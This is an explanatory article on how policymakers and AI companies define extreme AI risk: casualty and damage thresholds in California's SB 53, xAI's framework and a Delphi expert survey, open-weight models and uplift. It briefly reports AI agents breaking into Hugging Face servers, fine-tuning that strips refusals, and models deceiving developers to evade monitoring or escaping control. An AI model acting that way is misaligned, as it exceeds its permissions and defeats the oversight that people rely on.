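# Extreme risks from AI: casualty thresholds, biological and cyber attacks, and the problem of open-weight models

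## What do "extreme risk" and "open-weight model" mean?

Extreme risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are risks of very large-scale harm, which researchers, companies and lawmakers usually state as a number of deaths or a sum of money. The harms they name most often are biological attacks and large cyberattacks carried out by people with an AI model's help. They worry about general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of data and can then write code, summarise research or plan a long task. Many of the best-known models run on their provider's computers, and users reach them through an app or a website. Other developers publish their models as files that anyone can download, run and change. These are called open-weight models, and a central dispute in AI policy is how much danger they add compared with the good they do.

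### Why some writers set extreme risks apart

AI systems also cause everyday harms, such as inventing facts, producing faulty code, treating some groups of people worse than others and helping scammers write convincing messages. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word "extreme" for harm that would be very large even relative to how widely people use the system. Its criteria are tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or an upheaval such as a war between states.

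They drew the line for a practical reason. Developers already tested their models for gender and racial bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text, but very few tests measured whether a model could help someone cause harm on the largest scale. Rules such as the draft EU AI Act sorted AI systems by the setting in which people used them, but a model that can give workable instructions for a weapon is dangerous in any setting, even a seemingly harmless one such as homework help.

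In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that "catastrophic" risks are overlooked amid two more prominent debates, one about bias and discrimination today and one about human extinction. They ranked crises by what a state must do to cope. Local authorities can handle an emergency, while a disaster calls for a regional response. A catastrophe requires a response from the highest levels of the state and is at first beyond their control. An existential event would overwhelm every state at once. On this scale, an attack that killed several thousand people would be a catastrophe but nowhere near extinction, so someone can take extreme risks seriously without any view on whether AI could end humanity.

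Critics sometimes argue that discussing future disasters draws attention away from people whom AI harms now. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) counter that present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions, so work on one helps with the other. That is plausible for general measures such as incident reporting, but less so for specialised ones. For example, a test of whether a model can help grow a pathogen does not show whether it treats job applicants fairly.

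The evidence for extreme risks is also thinner than for some other AI harms, because extreme events are rare or have never happened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, described the empirical evidence as robust for some harms, including those from AI-generated media. For others, particularly those that depend on future abilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

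### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse, also called malicious use, means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. An accident happens when a system causes harm that nobody intended because it fails to work as its developer or user meant it to. Loss of control refers to scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

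Writers categorize AI risks slightly differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliability, and has a separate category for systemic risks, such as job losses, which arise from the spread of AI through society. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment, in which a system uses its abilities harmfully even though nobody is misusing it, and they leave out harm from models that are merely incompetent.

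Misuse differs from accident and loss of control because a person intends the harm. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions that in July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The break-in counts as an accident or loss of control because OpenAI did not intend it, but it would have been misuse if a criminal had directed the agents to do it. The categories can also overlap. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues pointed out that malicious people could deliberately give an autonomous system harmful goals, which starts as misuse and might end with a system that nobody can stop.

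The choice between hosting a model and publishing it matters most for misuse. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse than with a closed model. They did list some accidents that open release makes harder to deal with. For instance, a flaw in a popular model passes into everything people build on it, and the developer cannot force anyone to install a repaired version. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in the conclusions.

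### Three kinds of threshold

People who want to limit extreme risks must define the limit, and they do so in three ways that are easy to confuse. To see the difference, suppose a government fears that a new model will help somebody carry out a deadly attack.

| Term | In the invented case | What somebody must know to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | "10,000 deaths" | How many people the outcome would kill |
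| Risk threshold | "A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths" | How many it would kill, and how likely it is |
| Capability threshold | "The model can guide a novice through a dangerous task" | What the model can do |

A harm threshold sorts outcomes into extreme and not extreme by the amount of harm alone. A meteorite that killed 10,000 people could qualify, so the government also needs to know how likely an outcome is before deciding whether to worry about it. A risk threshold includes that likelihood. In the invented case, a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people works out at ten deaths a year on average, though in nearly every year the true number would be zero. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 3%. A danger with a one-in-ten yearly chance of killing 100 people has the same average, but it would fall below the harm threshold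 and so would not count as extreme. Setting a harm threshold means deciding that rare disasters deserve separate treatment from smaller, more frequent losses, even when the average number of deaths is the same.

Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. Engineers can estimate such figures from tests and long operating records, but nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted attacks.

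That is why AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, the most common kind in their safety frameworks according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A capability threshold is a stated ability that triggers extra safeguards, and a company can test for it before release. It is an imperfect proxy for risk because, as Koessler and colleagues noted, the danger also depends on how many people want to do harm, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. The invented model might guide novices perfectly without causing any deaths, because no novice tries to kill anyone or because the police catch the one who does.

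The labels in published documents are unreliable. OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds" for limits that Koessler and colleagues classed as capability thresholds, because they included neither likelihood nor a measure of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down a company that described severe harm in deaths and dollars but attached no probabilities to any specific risk, which meant it had a harm threshold but no quantitative risk threshold.

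### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units connected to each other. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with examples and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the output. After training, the weights contain what the model has learned.

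The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights, however, only requires copying a large file. Anyone who has the weights can also change the model's behaviour by continuing its training on new data. This is called fine-tuning, and it usually takes far less computing power than the original training.

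The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers, which receive users' requests and send back answers. The provider can therefore add safeguards, meaning measures against misuse, to the refusals already trained into the model. It can filter requests and answers, monitor use, and ban accounts. According to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned and reported the accounts, which it could spot partly because all the traffic passed through its own system.

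An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five differences this makes: more people get access to the model, they can alter it much more freely, they can run it on their own machines, the developer cannot take the weights back once copies exist, and by default the developer does not see how people use them. Running the model locally lets a hospital or a bank use it without sending confidential data to another company. The same properties also help attackers, who can fine-tune the model to stop it refusing harmful requests. Researchers call a safeguard's ability to survive such deliberate changes tamper resistance, and so far it has been low.

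The distinction between open-weight and closed models is less sharp in practice. Cloud companies host open-weight models for paying customers and can watch for abuse even if the developer cannot. Some providers of closed models let customers fine-tune them, which can weaken those models' refusals too. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but Tse and colleagues observed that the largest ones need substantial computing power and technical skill to run and fine-tune.

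Open-weight models in circulation by September 2026 included Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Hosted models from the same year included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both available for testing by June. All four were at or near the level of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

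A developer can make a closed model open-weight, but can't reverse the change. Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access to a hosted version, and published the full weights last. Until it published them, it could still have decided to keep them private.

### Why "open-weight" is not the same as "open-source"

Journalists and companies often call open-weight models open-source, which overstates what the developers have shared. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation behind a widely used definition of open-source software, requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose. To make that possible, the developer has to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially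 equivalent system.

As a compromise, developers who cannot share the data may keep them private, as long as they describe them fully. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains that this rule enables full reproducibility without requiring it, and that others are free to set stricter standards. Many well-known "open" models still don't meet the definition. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that neither Meta's Llama nor Google's Gemma qualifies. Some still use the term more loosely. CBS News treats a model as open-source if its source code is public, and so describes Kimi as both open-weight and open-source.

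The parts missing from an open-weight release matter a good deal for science, because nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without the training code and data (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). They matter much less for misuse, because a person can repurpose a model with the weights. A restrictive licence also offers little protection against misuse. *Beyond the Binary* cited allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

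### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools available. A model that explains how to do something dangerous may not add to the danger if the explanation is already in a library. To measure uplift, researchers give one group the model and another group only other tools, such as the internet, then compare how the groups do on the same task. In a hypothetical example, if 10% of novices succeed with the internet and 25% succeed with the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

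The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what already exists, including the risk from other models and from the internet. Suppose that an older open-weight model already lets 24 novices in 100 succeed, and that publishing a new one raises this to 25. Even if the new model gives a large uplift over the internet, the marginal risk of releasing it is small unless many more people can get or run it than the older one.

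Much depends on what the open model is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues compared open models with both closed models and older technology such as web search. An equally capable hosted model is a fair comparison only to the extent that an attacker can get past its safeguards. If the safeguards hold, the attacker can't get its help, and the open release adds more than a comparison of abilities would suggest. The baseline also changes, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warned that small increases can add up even when each release looks acceptable on its own. In the invented case, ten successive releases that each add one success in 100 would together add ten in 100.

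## How many deaths make an AI risk extreme, and who says so?

There is no agreed number of deaths that makes an AI risk extreme. Published thresholds range from more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, in a Californian law, to 800 million deaths, in a forecasting tournament. A survey of AI experts used more than 1 million deaths. Most definitions also include an amount of financial damage as an alternative, so an event can count as catastrophic even if nobody dies. People who repeat the figures sometimes leave out the alternatives, so the exact wording is worth checking.

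### Tens of thousands of deaths, or 10,000?

A threshold of 10,000 deaths would fall in the middle of this range, but its origin is hard to trace. The nearest published wording comes from Shevlane and colleagues, who gave "tens of thousands of lives lost" as an example of extreme harm. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper on the risks and benefits of publishing AI models, repeats their measure as "killing tens of thousands of people". None of the definitions discussed below uses 10,000 as a death toll either. Anyone who gives 10,000 as the definition has probably rounded "tens of thousands" down to its lowest possible value.

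The rounding makes little difference when a company tests a model, because nobody can predict the death toll of an AI-assisted attack closely enough to tell 10,000 from 20,000. It would matter more in a law, where a court might have to decide whether an attack that killed 12,000 people counts.

Shevlane and colleagues introduced their figures with "e.g.", and did not intend a sharp line. They also counted harm as extreme if it sufficiently disrupted the social and political order. Their examples included a war between states, a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse, and the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. The last two are not measured in deaths, so the definition is much wider than the casualty figure suggests. It is also harder to apply, since people disagree about whether public debate has got worse and what is to blame.

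They also cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The question did not specify a number of deaths, so each researcher had to imagine how many people such a war would kill.

### From "mass casualties" to more than 50 people

California's legislature first tried to regulate extreme AI risks with the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, which dealt with "critical harms". One of these was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in "mass casualties", but the bill's list of definitions doesn't include a number for that term.

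The legislators added an alternative to the casualty threshold, at least $500 million in damage, for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and for serious crimes that a model commits with little human supervision. They added no such alternative for weapons of mass destruction. A radiological attack that made a city centre unusable without hurting many people would not have met the definition for weapons, whatever the clean-up cost, though a catch-all clause for harms of comparable severity might still have covered it.

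Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts to propose a framework for regulation. The legislature then passed a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and this time it chose a number. The text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

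- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The incident must also happen in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

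Serious injuries count as much as deaths under this definition, so a chemical attack that badly injured 60 people and killed none could qualify. Even an analysis written for legislators, *SB 53* (2025) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shortens the threshold to "more than 50 deaths" in its opening summary, although it gives the full wording later.

The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up over many small events. If 100 people, acting separately, each used the same model to help them kill ten others, a thousand people would die, but no single incident would cross the threshold. SB 1047 was more flexible, at least for cyberattacks, because it covered damage from a "series" of them.

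The law's wording on cyberattacks is narrower still, covering attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. Read literally, it leaves out an attack that a criminal directs step by step with a model's help, however many people die. The wording on biological and chemical weapons has no such limit, since it covers expert-level help to a human attacker.

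SB 53 also builds a version of marginal risk into its definition. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. So a developer can argue that a dangerous answer is already in a textbook, but not that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. SB 1047 had a looser rule that ruled out only other "covered" models as public sources, initially those that cost more than $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune. Information from a cheaper AI model could therefore have counted as already public.

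New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), it now sets the same threshold as California, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) use a similar scale in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They expect an AI catastrophe to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They chose this scale to match a major natural disaster, and note that it is consistent with both SB 53 and the most severe tier of China's national disaster relief plan. A threshold in the dozens is therefore close to the point at which a government would place an earthquake or flood in its highest class of disaster.

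### Company policies with and without numbers

METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, compared twelve AI companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, applies to models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. Neither threshold specifies a number of deaths.

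Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Anterola and colleagues found that version 2.2 described a dangerous cyberattack ability but put off deciding on a threshold, and that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the cyberattack category. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, but under version 3.0 no test result commits the company to extra safeguards.

Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a harm threshold. Its limit for cyberattacks is a level of help that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". This defines the limit by its outcome but gives no number, so two people could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while the understanding of frontier AI risk is still developing.

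A company can word its capability thresholds this way and still state, in deaths and dollars, the scale of harm it is worried about. The capability threshold still triggers the safeguards.

The EU took a similar approach in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Zhang and colleagues list the four kinds of catastrophic risk it covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that follow Measure 4.1 of the code, which METR quotes, must define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They may also include estimates of risk, but the measure doesn't specify a number of deaths.

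xAI, the company behind the Grok models, did publish a number. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) focuses on requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. When a user makes such a request, Grok is supposed to apply heightened safeguards, although xAI may make exceptions for trusted users and for information that is easy to find online.

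xAI's wording resembles that of California's SB 53, but it counts only deaths, while the law also counts serious injuries. xAI also includes cyberattacks whether or not a person directs them. If a model acting on its own attacked a hospital network and killed 70 people, the deaths would exceed California's threshold but not xAI's. If a person directed the attack and 150 people died, xAI's definition would cover it, but California's might not.

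### A million deaths: the Delphi study

The highest threshold in recent work on AI policy comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round.

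The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and misaligned AI. The experts judged the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the number of answers ranged from 34 to 163 per risk. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. An expert who put 20 points on the top level was giving a 20% chance of catastrophe.

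MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the study's data, has published the full scale. For physical harm, "substantial" means 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" means from mass casualties up to 1 million deaths, and "catastrophic" means more than 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. The scale has nine other columns, for harms such as financial loss, damage to democracy and loss of privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level reached by any of those harms.

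An outcome could therefore count as catastrophic in the study without any deaths. Financial losses of more than $100 billion were enough, as was the global loss of privacy or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

The experts gave two risks roughly a one-in-five chance of catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments take no extra measures:

- The average estimate for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, a category for people who deliberately use AI to attack others, was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%.
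- For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or failure, the estimate was 21.5%, with an interval of 16.9% to 26.4%.

The categories overlap, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledged, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in either.

Power centralisation came next at 18.0%, followed by competition between developers at 16.6%. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. When they assumed that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective measures against the risks, their estimates for weapons and dangerous capabilities both fell to 12%, but no estimate fell below 5%.

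News coverage made these results sound deadlier than they are. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The opening mentioned only deaths, although the threshold could also be met by financial losses or social damage, as the article explained further down. It also suggested that the estimate might refer to AI gaining an ability, but the experts were judging the resulting harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, states more carefully that catastrophic outcomes could include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or other harms.

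The study can't show how much of the 21% refers to mass death, because the experts did not give separate probabilities for each kind of harm. Some of it could refer to financial losses from cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, including spending on defence, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An expert who took the question to be about total losses over five years would compare AI's contribution with about $2.5 trillion, and AI would only have to add 4% to that to pass $100 billion. That expert and one thinking of an engineered pandemic could both have put 20 points on "catastrophic", and their answers would count the same in the average.

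The choice of experts may also have pushed the estimates up. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and some had nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whom the team invited directly or colleagues suggested, 163 completed the survey. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues noted that specialists in earlier research often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best general forecasters did. The team described its percentages as a summary of expert beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies.

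Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. One tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity, with no alternative criterion as easy to meet as $100 billion in losses. The higher threshold must explain part of the gap, but the forecasters were also different people, and nobody has asked the same group about both definitions.

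Saeri and colleagues rightly warned against combining the 18 risks into one figure, because they never asked about the combined chance and the outcomes are probably linked. A war that started with an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, might count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition at the same time. Eighteen 10% chances would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but that calculation assumes the risks are independent.

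The comparisons between risks are probably more reliable than the percentages, because an expert who exaggerates every danger may still rank them sensibly, but most of the top risks are too close together to rank with confidence. The study is good evidence that specialists take misuse seriously, but weak evidence that there is a one-in-five chance of an attack killing a million people by 2030.

### The thresholds compared

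The table below sets out the numerical thresholds alongside SB 1047's "mass casualties". New York's figures are the same as California's.

| Source | People | Money | Counted over | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, from the California Legislature, August 2024 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million, for some harms | One event, or a series of cyberattacks | To stop the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
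| SB 53, in AGORA, September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident | To make developers disclose how they manage risks, and report incidents |
| Zhang and colleagues, June 2026 | At least dozens of casualties | Billions of dollars | One catastrophe | To propose emergency preparations in China |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion | Not specified | To identify requests that need stronger safeguards |
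| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Tens of thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | To decide which dangers new tests should look for |
| Saeri and colleagues, June 2026 | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Harm from one type of risk over five years | To compare 24 risks |

The financial thresholds don't rise in proportion to the death thresholds. SB 53 pairs 50 people killed or seriously injured with $1 billion, which is $20 million per person. xAI's figures give $10 million per death. The definition by Shevlane and colleagues is less precise, but reading it as 20,000 deaths and $200 billion also gives $10 million per death. In the Delphi study, the ratio is only $100,000 per death. Its financial threshold is therefore much lower relative to its death threshold than in the other definitions, which is another reason not to read "catastrophic"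 as "a million people die".

The same event can also be rated differently depending on which definition someone uses and, on the Delphi scale, whether they count deaths or financial cost. An attack that killed 51 people would cross California's threshold but be only "substantial" on the Delphi scale, the middle of its five levels. One that killed 20,000 people and cost $200 billion would be extreme by Shevlane and colleagues' definition. On the Delphi scale, it would be "severe" by its deaths and "catastrophic" by its cost.

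Saeri and colleagues knew their levels might not match across different kinds of harm. They suggested that permanent authoritarian rule, which they placed alongside 1 million deaths, might be closer to 100 million. Any scale that covers both deaths and the loss of democracy requires such comparisons, and people with different values will make them differently.

### Why a reporting law sets a low figure

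The thresholds of 50 people and 1 million differ largely because they serve different purposes. SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. Most of its rules apply to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the approach "very light-touch" because the law does not prescribe a particular safety standard.

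A low casualty threshold puts relatively little burden on companies if crossing it only leads to assessment and disclosure. A high threshold would defeat the purpose, because developers who had to plan only for events that kill a million people could ignore an attack that killed 5,000, and the state would learn little from the smaller disasters that might serve as a warning.

The threshold for reporting incidents is even lower. Developers must normally report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a frontier model's weights or the loss of control of a model, for example, qualifies if it causes any death or bodily injury. Other incidents qualify without any injury, such as when a model deceives its developer to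 get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The 50-person figure therefore sets the scale of disaster that companies must plan for, but the state can learn of problems well before a disaster that large happens.

xAI's low threshold makes sense for a similar reason. If Grok wrongly refuses a harmless question about a virus, one user loses some time. The company can afford to make that mistake often if it prevents even one attack that kills 100 people, although researchers who work with viruses might see it differently.

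The Delphi study needed a high threshold because it had to compare very different risks on one scale, and the top level would be of little use if many risks had already reached it. The team first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a trial because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Since "severe" losses end at $10 billion, this left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level.

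Shevlane and colleagues needed a high threshold because they judged harm relative to how widely a system is used. A system with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to dozens of deaths through ordinary mistakes, so a threshold of 50 would not have separated extreme risks from everyday ones. They also noted that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail when they attempt harm on an extreme scale. A high threshold therefore focuses testing on the abilities that would help such groups succeed, such as finding unknown flaws in software or giving workable instructions for a biological weapon.

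Purpose does not explain everything, however, because heavier duties do not always lead to higher thresholds. SB 1047 would have placed much heavier duties on developers than SB 53 does, including yearly audits, the ability to shut a model down, and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Yet its financial threshold was half of SB 53's. When legislators later faced opposition to SB 53, they made other concessions. They raised the yearly revenue above which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a requirement for independent audits.

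The precise figures also seem somewhat arbitrary. The findings at the start of SB 53 mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but give no reason for choosing 50 people over 20 or 200. A legislature has to choose some threshold, and a round number similar to those in other definitions of a major disaster is easier to defend than a more exact one, because nobody knows enough to justify that precision.

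## How does a number of deaths become a decision about a model?

A harm threshold alone can't determine whether a company should release a model, because it leaves out how likely the harm is. Almost any powerful technology could contribute to 10,000 deaths through some chain of events. Before the threshold can affect a decision, someone has to estimate how much the model raises the chance of such an outcome, choose how large a rise is acceptable, and turn that limit into something a company can test before release. Researchers have tried this for cyberattacks, using many guessed numbers, but they have too little evidence to produce a figure for biological attacks.

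### Two risks with the same average

Suppose that releasing one model would add a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is ten deaths a year on average, or ten expected deaths. Releasing another model would add a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, which is also ten expected deaths a year.

One reason to treat the two models alike is that a life is worth the same however many other people die in the same event. A government that paid more per expected death to prevent the larger attack would save fewer lives on average for the same money. Koessler and colleagues make the related point that developers who measure every danger in the same unit, such as expected deaths, can avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting another that is just as large.

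There are also good reasons to treat the million-death attack as worse. It would probably do more than a hundred times the damage of the smaller one, since it could overwhelm hospitals and governments that would still function after 10,000 deaths. People made aviation and nuclear power safer by learning from accidents, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that this may not work for AI if some harms are irreversible or global.

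Wrong estimates are also harder to notice for the rarer attack. If both probabilities were ten times higher than estimated, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one of the smaller attacks over thirty years, which would warn people that the estimate was too low. The chance of the larger attack over the same period would be only 0.3%, so people would probably keep trusting the wrong estimate.

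Regulators in other industries often don't rely on a single average. Koessler and colleagues found that limits on deaths usually consist of several pairs of numbers, each giving a death toll and how often it may occur. The pairs form a line on a graph, and a steeper line means the regulator is stricter about large accidents. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, the two models above count as equally risky. If it falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise, a limit of 1 in 1,000 for 10,000 deaths becomes 1 in 10 million for a million deaths. The first model would then be exactly at its limit, and the second would exceed its limit by a factor of 100.

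None of this shows whether ten expected deaths a year is acceptable. Many industries use two limits to judge whether a risk is acceptable. For example, the British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant is the upper one, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A common rule for risks in between requires operators to keep reducing them until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics say this rule is vague and can stifle innovation.

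An AI regulator could copy the arrangement, but it would also have to weigh a model's benefits. A model that speeds up vaccine development might save more than ten lives a year. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to make such choices, because the public bears the risk.

### Putting deaths and dollars on one scale

The harm thresholds imply exchange rates between casualties and money, ranging from $100,000 per death in the Delphi survey of AI experts to $20 million per person in California's SB 53.

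The gap matters when comparing deaths and financial losses directly. Suppose a company can prevent only one of two attacks, one that would kill 1,000 people and another that would cost $5 billion. At SB 53's rate, 1,000 deaths are equivalent to $20 billion, so the company should prevent the deaths, but at the Delphi survey's rate they are equivalent to $100 million, so it should prevent the financial loss.

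Deaths and monetary damage are alternative ways to cross each threshold, and neither definition equates them. The comparison therefore shows only which criterion is easier to meet in each definition, not that California values a life at $20 million or that the experts value one at $100,000. SB 53's casualty figure also includes serious injuries.

Governments use a figure called the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on safety measures. Anterola and colleagues considered using the US Department of Transportation's figure to express the harm from biological attacks in dollars, but they counted casualties instead because the conversion would have added another contestable number. They measured cyberattacks in dollars, so their results for the two dangers can't be added or ranked without that conversion.

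### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues describe how a limit on risk can become a limit on what a model can do. After someone sets the risk threshold, researchers build a risk model, a map of the ways an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. They use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold unless the company added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. Mapping every path to harm is unrealistic for a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios.

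In a hypothetical case, a government permits an AI model to add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. It believes one group makes a serious attempt every ten years. If the model raises such a group's chance of success by one percentage point, it adds one-tenth of 1%, or 1 in 1,000, to the yearly chance, which is the government's limit. The capability threshold is therefore a rise of one percentage point in a group's chance of success.

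If one group made an attempt every year instead, the same limit would allow a rise of only a tenth of a point. So the right threshold for the AI model depends heavily on how many people want to carry out an attack, which no test of the model can measure.

Even a rise from 1% of groups succeeding without the model to 2% succeeding with it would be very hard to detect. An experiment would need about 2,300 groups on each side to have a good chance of detecting it. Nobody can run such an experiment with real attacks, so researchers have to test some of the steps and estimate the rest.

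Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step way of doing this:

1. Define scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Build a risk model that breaks each scenario into steps.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, that track the relevant abilities.
5. Estimate how much a model with given scores would help an attacker.
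6. Combine the estimates into an overall figure.

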